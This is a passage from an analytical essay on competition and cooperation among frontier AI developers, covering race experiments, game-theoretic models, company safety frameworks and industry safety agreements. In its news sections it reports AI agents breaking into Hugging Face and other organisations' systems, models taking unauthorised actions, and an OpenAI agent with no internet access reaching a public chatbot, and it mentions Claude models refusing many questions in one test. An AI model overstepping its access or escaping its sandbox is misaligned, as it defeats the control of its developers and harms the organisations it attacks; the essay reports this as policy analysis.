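The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could have a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

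A nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% illustrates the temptation to be unsafe. Two players who are always safe get 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, she wins the whole prize, and her expected payoff is about 99 after allowing for a 10% risk of a setback. If both are always unsafe, each has an expected payoff of only about 7.

Players chose "unsafe" more than half the time in every group. From the second round on, they did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The difference between the 10% group and each of the others was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it was not. Players who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not take more in the race.

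They then looked for other explanations. A player's odds of choosing "unsafe" were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In a more detailed analysis, the figure was about 1.8 for players who had just been safe themselves. In a further model, which allowed some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Players probably responded to their opponents' risk-taking, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

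The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The increase was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers had not planned either test in advance.

The experiment also differs from the developers' problem because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. Players therefore had no chance to show whether they cared about endangering anyone else. It is still discouraging that so many risked a setback to themselves. If developers respond to one another as these players seem to have, one company's shortcut could spread through the industry even if nobody there liked taking risks.

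*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a follow-up in which language models played the same game, including versions with more than two companies. The models tended towards extreme policies, while people varied more.

### Whether self-interest is enough

If an AI catastrophe would ruin the developers too, they may not need to share the safety goal for its own sake. It might be enough for each to cooperate purely out of self-interest.

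Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) defend a view of this kind, mainly about countries, in *Against racing to AGI*. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They argue that racing is worse than its supporters think because it leaves less time for safety research and for laws and institutions to adapt, and could make nuclear war more likely. They therefore lower each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race.

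They also think winning the race is worth less than it seems, because a rival could steal the leading AI model or stay close enough behind to avoid being dominated. This lowers the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as when neither races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the winner might lose control of the AI that was supposed to make it dominant.

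These payoffs don't quite establish that restraint is in each side's interest, because a selfish player never does worse by racing than by holding back. Racing and restraint both bring 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing brings 1 and restraint brings 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that cooperation has further benefits and that a side which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They consider a rival that is certain to race unrealistic and take no position on what to do about one.

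Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, a catastrophe that everyone would suffer doesn't deter anyone, however terrible it is. Suppose the first of two companies to deploy a powerful AI gains 10, and the deployment has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company loses 100. The first company then expects −10 and the second −20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather be first than second. If each stood to lose 1,000 instead, they would expect −190 and −200, and being first would still be better by 10, because the catastrophe harms both companies equally whichever deploys first.

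The size of the catastrophe cancels out only because the risk is the same whoever goes first and the rival will go ahead in any case. It would matter again if a company's restraint reduced the total risk. That can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that is clearly ahead controls how far the most advanced AI gets beyond what is safe. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found restraint to be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says their result differs from his because they studied players who had not yet begun to race. The hopeful models are closer to describing developers who can observe one another and slow down in response, while Tan's is closer to describing those who each expect the other to deploy regardless.

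Even the hopeful models assume that a disaster would ruin the companies that caused it, but many serious harms would fall mainly on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If criminals used an AI model to design a disease that killed people in another country, for example, the AI's developer might never be identified and might lose very little.

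The pacing calculation can show how much this matters. Suppose each disaster destroys only a tenth of the firms' profits and leaves them in business, so disasters can happen repeatedly. The table compares firms that count only their own profits with firms that also count a loss to other people equal to eight years of profit.

| What each disaster does to the firms | Hazard at which firms that want only profit prefer joint pacing | Hazard at which firms that also count others' losses prefer it |
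|---|---|---|
| Ends their profits | 15% a year | 5% a year |
| Destroys a tenth of their profits | 150% a year | 7% a year |

A hazard of 150% a year means an average of three disasters every two years. Firms that want only profit would tolerate almost that many before they preferred to slow down together. For firms that also count the losses of others, who suffers most makes little difference, and the cutoff rises only from 5% to 7%. Eight years of profit is also very little compared with a disaster that kills millions of people. For a company earning $10 billion a year, it comes to $80 billion.

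So self-interest could be enough to make developers cooperate against dangers that would destroy them, if they recognise the danger and can see what their rivals are doing. It is a poor basis for cooperation against harms that their businesses would survive.

A government could narrow the gap by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Tan finds that either large enough liability or an agreement to share the winner's prize would stop companies from deploying AI too early. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tan thinks liability would still deter companies, because they can't tell in advance whether a failure would be small enough to get them sued. Liability therefore gives a selfish company a reason to avoid failures it could survive, but it deters the worst failures only to the extent that the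 company can't tell the two kinds apart beforehand.

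## Market incentives and each developer's own safety commitments

Besides courts, customers and insurers can put commercial pressure on developers to be careful, and so can the fear that one company's accident will discredit the rest. Developers have also published their own safety policies, and how they act when those policies become expensive to follow is some of the best evidence about their motives.

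### When safety pays

Business customers will pay for safety that protects them. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* lists the drug companies Pfizer and Novo Nordisk and the insurer AIG among Anthropic's customers. Companies like these answer to regulators for their mistakes, so a model that leaks data or invents results could cost them a great deal. They can also test for such faults before they buy.

Insurance could reward caution that customers never notice, because an insurer can charge careless developers more before anything goes wrong. But insurers can do this only if they can estimate the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. An insurer that doesn't cover those claims has no reason to charge developers less for reducing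 the risk.

Companies may also protect each other's reputations. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect their plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An accident at one AI developer could likewise turn the public against the others. But AI developers compete for customers, whereas most of the utilities sold power in separate regions and so lost no customers by helping one another.

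Developers earn little from safety work when buyers can't see it, when the harm it prevents falls on other people, or when it takes time that a rival can use to win customers. For example, OpenAI monitors its models during training, but a customer who compares the finished product with a rival's will not see any benefit. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

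Experts also think the harm would fall largely on outsiders. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. They also ranked competition between developers or states among the five most severe risks and, on average, gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years.

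### Why rivals might share safety research

On one argument, selfish developers will share safety research but not research that makes their models more capable. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can easily show that Claude can, and the customer switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic will find it hard to show that Claude wouldn't, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. The worst failures also can't be undone and would leave no customers to win over.

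Suppose there are three developers, and each will have an accident unless it adopts a certain safety method. If customers can't tell whose AI is safer, each developer loses 1 unit of business for every accident, no matter who has it. If customers can tell, the developer that has the accident loses 3 units, and each of the others gains 1 from customers who switch. The table shows how much better off the inventor of the method is than if nobody used it.

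| | Inventor keeps the method secret | Inventor shares it with both rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers can't tell whose AI is safer** | 1 | 3 |
| **Customers can tell** | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, the inventor gains by sharing. But if the method cost 4 to develop, no selfish developer would pay for it, even though it would save the three of them 9 in total. If the argument is right, the industry will share its safety research freely but do too little of it.

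Researchers at rival developers do publish safety work together, as the argument predicts, but its assumption that customers can't attribute failures is only partly right. Customers know whose agents broke into Hugging Face, but they can't easily tell whether another developer would be safer. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI Slows Advanced AI Development After Cyberattack* reports that in late July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

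Safety research and capability research also overlap. Some safety research teaches a model when to refuse a request. Customers notice when one model refuses harmless requests that another will answer, so a selfish developer would keep that kind of research to itself.

Sharing a costly safeguard can be good for business. If OpenAI persuaded its rivals to adopt its monitoring system, they would have to pay for the extra computing too. So a developer that publishes its safety methods may want AI to be safe whoever builds it, or it may only want to protect its market.

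### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that a careful company at the front of the industry can lead its rivals to raise their safety standards. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results and said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and that some companies had built filters like its own against biological weapons. It also said that the policies had helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks.

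The order of events fits this account but doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the change. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. Dubach suggests that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies independently. Google's timing gives this some support, because its framework came out four days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised governments to publish such documents.

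Dubach also thinks that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor. This is less convincing, because companies often copy a successful competitor, especially if they think its safety record helps it attract customers and staff.

The best evidence for a race to the top is Altman's more recent promise to admit outside evaluators. He made it on the same day as Amodei and called Amodei's proposal a "great idea", according to ABC News, so he can't have arrived at it independently. But giving evaluators desks and laptops costs little compared with delaying a model.

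It is much less clear that expensive practices spread. Anthropic says it could afford its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, but that one company may be unable to meet the higher standards it once planned. One of those standards is security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, which a report by the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible".

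Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. A company will struggle to persuade its competitors to pay for precautions against a danger that it can't prove even to itself.

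### How the safety frameworks treat rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. The exception still drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation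 of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it said it would revise the framework.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a rival has already released a model that helps criminals write malware, a second such model may add little danger, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards and still meet the condition. This reasoning works for misuse, because criminals need only one model, but it works badly for loss of control, because each additional system that might escape is a new danger.

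Anthropic has changed its policy more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original version, the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Moon, 2026).

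Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet, so it weakened its promise before the promise had been tested.

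An appendix sets out three promises that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
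| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for a similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps double the pace of AI progress. None of the three promises requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a developer would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the promises don't cover. In April it had also clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, but that statement doesn't commit it to pausing.

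Google DeepMind makes a similar point about rivals in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where it writes that some precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In an earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem". These statements give Google a reason to relax its precautions if its rivals are careless, but they don't commit it to doing so. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment, with little external accountability.

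We can't tell from conditional commitments like these whether a company shares the safety goal. Like Sugden's team reasoners, a developer that shares the goal but lacks assurance about its rivals will refuse to slow down alone. A selfish developer will also refuse, so the two should behave differently only when their rivals are demonstrably careful.

OpenAI's exception covers only careless rivals, so it reveals little about OpenAI's motives. Anthropic's first two promises are more informative, because they cover situations where a selfish company would often press its advantage. If Anthropic delayed a model that was well ahead of everyone else's, or delayed one to match careful rivals' precautions, that would be good evidence that it valued safety for more than its effect on profits.

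But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company has abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Even so, its rivals now have less reason to count on the remaining promises.

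### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its most advanced work. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other research jobs were waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety work.

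The halt was only partial. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work, most deployment and most research continued.

OpenAI might also have stopped for selfish reasons. The break-in had caught its officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company that can't control its own test systems risks lawsuits and further embarrassment if it carries on. OpenAI also faced political pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders, who had threatened action in the Senate, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).

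The delay to Astra is better evidence that OpenAI cares about safety. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily. OpenAI therefore slowed a valuable product because of possible harm, before the product was known to have caused any. According to Axios, this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

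OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI could not have gone ahead as usual without breaking its word. It could have interpreted the ambiguous test results more favourably, but it didn't. However, it released Astra less than four weeks after the announcement, and a warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's abilities.

The second halt came later in September, after an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way, on September 20, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company again paused training its most advanced models and said it would not resume until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. The agent had done far less damage than those that attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI seems to have become more willing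 to stop. But by then it had admitted to dozens of other incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and another serious one would have hurt the company badly.

OpenAI did not make either halt conditional on its rivals slowing down too. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have kept both halts as short as possible, but a careful company that believed it had solved the problem might have done the same. OpenAI's motives would be clearer if it stopped work because of a danger that had not yet embarrassed it, and stayed stopped for months while a rival caught up.

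One of Anthropic's best-documented sacrifices followed its refusal to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Dubach describes, and a federal appeals court upheld such a designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web. This shows that Anthropic will accept a serious loss for a principle, but the dispute was about how a customer could use its models, not how fast Anthropic should improve them.

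Dubach puts more weight on November 2023, when OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach argues that Amodei could not have given up more to show he was sincere about safety. But this is weak evidence that Amodei wanted to share the goal, because a merger would have removed one competitor from the race. He may have doubted that he could make OpenAI careful, or he may have preferred to run his own company.

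Google DeepMind raised its security standard in April 2026, but that is not comparable to halting training. If Axios is right that OpenAI's delay was the first of its kind, neither Google nor Anthropic had slowed a model because of cyber risks before OpenAI did.

### Stock market listings and investor pressure

On September 12, the day he endorsed pacing, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that Altman thought this would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so and wanted to work on what safety and alignment would require and how industry and governments could cooperate.

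The delay could be costly, since OpenAI gives up a chance to raise money from the public while its main rival takes one. But there were also commercial reasons to delay. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, note that fears about AI had grown sharply in the preceding days. OpenAI would also have had to explain the escaped agents to investors in its prospectus. Postponing a share sale doesn't slow training, and it may even increase the pressure to release impressive products, because a company that hopes to list next year has to show investors that it is growing.

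Anthropic went public in November. New shareholders have little control over its board, but they can sell. At a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a safety delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost shareholders about $75 billion. Anthropic's staff would bear some of that loss, and they may find it harder to argue for a pause if their savings depend on the share price.

A stock market listing could help, because shareholders in a listed American company can sue if it misleads them. That gives Anthropic more reason than before to keep its safety promises, though it also encourages its lawyers to make them vague.

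Google's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for many years and earns most of its money from advertising, so Google could withstand a long delay more easily than either rival. However, Alphabet's shareholders also expect the company to keep up in AI.

### Whether rewards weaken the motive

If customers, courts and investors all rewarded caution, developers would have more selfish reasons to be careful. Some economists think such rewards can weaken people's willingness to do the right thing for its own sake.

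Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave the best-known example in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents 10 shekels (then about $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, but came to see the extra time as something they could buy.

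The size of the reward also matters. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini asked students to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who received only a fixed fee answered about 28 correctly. An extra payment of a tenth of a shekel per correct answer lowered the average to about 23, but a whole shekel raised it to nearly 35. A small fine for an AI developer might therefore be worse than no fine, while a large one could still work.

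Samuel Bowles argues in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that the effect of an incentive depends on what people take it to mean. When Boston's fire department limited firefighters to 15 days of sick leave and docked their pay for taking more, ten times as many called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before. They seem to have felt that the department no longer trusted them. By contrast, Ireland's small tax on plastic bags in 2002 cut their use by more than 90% within weeks. The government had presented the tax as a way to protect the countryside, so the tax reinforced people's reasons for using fewer bags.

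Applying these findings to companies requires caution. A company doesn't feel insulted, and AI developers have so much money at stake that incentives could be large enough to change their behaviour. But companies act through people, and executives can react much as parents and firefighters do. In a trust experiment with chief executives in Costa Rica, Ernst Fehr and John List (2004) found that the executives returned less money to a partner who threatened to fine them for returning too little. They returned the most to a partner who could have made the threat but chose not to.

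A company can also lose its concern for safety without anyone in it caring less. If managers approve safety work only when it helps sales, they will tend to promote people who are good at finding such work. The company may then have few people left who would defend a precaution that customers don't want.

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, describes a further problem. When a good deed is rewarded, observers can't tell whether the person did it for the reward, so they learn less about her character from it. The same is true of companies, and it affects how far rivals can trust each other. If the market paid Anthropic well for being careful, OpenAI would see more caution but learn less about whether Anthropic would stay careful once the payments stopped.

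## Safety agreements between developers

Developers that can't tell why a competitor is being careful can still ask it for a promise. A safety agreement can reassure developers that already share the safety goal and put pressure on those that don't. Working on the agreement together may also lead their staff to see themselves as one group. An agreement's effect depends on who checks compliance and what happens to a developer that breaks it.

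| Agreement | Who made it | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety framework and hold back models they can't make safe enough | Anyone who reads the frameworks | Criticism |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The forum's member companies | To tell each other about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The members | No published penalty |
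| Joint testing, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | To test each other's models and publish the results | Each other | Nothing; it was a pilot |
| Access for evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, each for itself | To let outside experts work inside the company | The evaluators | Criticism |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | To set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | Each company's own team, auditor and board | No stated penalty |
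| Paris Call, November 2026 | About ten companies and several governments | To disclose risks and be able to shut models down | Nobody in particular | No stated penalty |
| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | To replace vulnerable encryption in their own systems by mid-2027 | Nobody in particular | No stated penalty |

### How large a penalty has to be

The earlier illustrative prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of what checks and penalties need to achieve. In it, a selfish developer that sees a probability *p* of its rival being careful gains 5 − 4*p* by rushing rather than being careful. Suppose an agreement adds a penalty for rushing, and let *P* be the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The developer will then be careful if *P* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than (5 − *P*)/4.

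| Expected penalty for rushing (*P*) | When a selfish developer is careful |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never |
| 2 | If it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to be careful |
| 3 | If it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful |
| 4 | If it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to be careful |
| More than 5 | Always |

If an inspector catches every breach but can't act on them, *P* stays at zero, so inspection alone won't restrain a selfish developer unless its rivals respond to what the inspector finds. Inspection alone may be enough for a developer that already values its rival's success.

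### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds.

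Most of the leading developers published a frontier safety policy or a draft of one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025. xAI published only a draft by the deadline, and then missed its own deadline for the final version.

The frameworks' quality is a bigger problem than their number. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Some companies were also slow to be as open as they had promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish even a short account of its safety tests. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, but Google said it was keeping its commitments.

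Companies made an earlier set of voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, with similar results. Jennifer Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that the 16 companies involved had earned, on average, only about half the available points for showing publicly that they were keeping their promises. They averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft. A company might have good security and say little about it, but that wouldn't reassure its rivals.

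Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause if it can't put adequate safeguards in place, which is hard to reconcile with what it promised at Seoul. But each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them, so Anthropic can argue that it has broken no promise. If the companies had made what Margaret Gilbert calls a joint commitment, Anthropic's rivals could have claimed that it needed their consent, but they did not. The Seoul commitments seem to have been separate promises that the companies made on the same day.

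### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that could endanger the public.

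Selfish companies could want such an agreement. If Google learns of a trick that gets past its safeguards, it loses little by warning OpenAI, which may do the same in future. A company risks more by reporting that its own model has become dangerous, because rivals then learn how far its research has got. The forum has published little about what information its members share, so outsiders can't tell whether they pass on warnings that could put them at a disadvantage.

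In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions but made more mistakes.

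The exercise is decent evidence of good faith, because both companies published results that favoured their rival. It showed that competitors can test each other's models without revealing how they build them, since the testers needed only the kind of access that software developers buy. But with that access, they could not have seen whether the other company was cutting corners in training or using a more dangerous model internally.

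The two companies remained rivals. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. This is close to Bratman's view of how competitors can cooperate, in which their plans fit together for one purpose and conflict for others.

### The standards body planned in September 2026

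Claims Journal reports that on September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared the collaboration to the way airlines help each other with safety. The work began before Amodei published his essay on September 12, so the essay can't have caused it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis's proposal in July for a mostly industry-funded organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. The proposed organisation was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported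 that the three companies hoped to launch the standards body by early 2027, without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organization tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) says it would also work out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. That could be its most useful task, since promises such as those made at Seoul leave much to each company's interpretation.

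FINRA is a misleading model in one respect, because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. FINRA can fine its members, and a firm it expels can't go on selling securities to the public. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could carry on as before, unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with companies that lacked the body's approval.

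The three companies had wanted a body with federal backing. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the plan reportedly stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to join the first round of evaluations, so such a body would mainly reassure companies that already wanted to be careful.

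Smaller competitors worry instead that the leading companies will write safety standards that favor themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the leading companies writing them. Google could easily afford to meet a standard that requires hundreds of staff, but the expense would ruin a small company, even if the companies that wrote the standard were sincere about safety.

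### The White House accord and outside evaluators

Meta and Nvidia did sign a weaker agreement. On September 29 they joined Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should have four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

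1. Controls on what its models can do and on whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In October the task force that oversees it told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

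*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. These dates make it easier to identify a company that does nothing, but they don't include a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed the deadlines.

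A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution. AI developers could copy this arrangement by paying into a common fund and having a standards body choose the auditors and pay them from it.

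Embedded evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, ABC News reports, so they would see more than an ordinary auditor. Anthropic's were at work by November, but Altman gave no date for OpenAI's. The first fixed date for outside scrutiny at OpenAI is therefore the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor, who need not work on site.

Even if Anthropic gives evaluators access, OpenAI will not be more confident in Anthropic's caution unless the evaluators can report their findings to OpenAI, or at least confirm that Anthropic is keeping its promises. Evaluators who also worked inside OpenAI could compare the two companies, but each company would have to trust them with its secrets.

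### The Paris Call and the cryptography statement

Six countries and ten companies initially signed the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration stayed open to new signatories, and the Dutch government's copy lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, as did Cohere, despite Gomez's complaint about cartels. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

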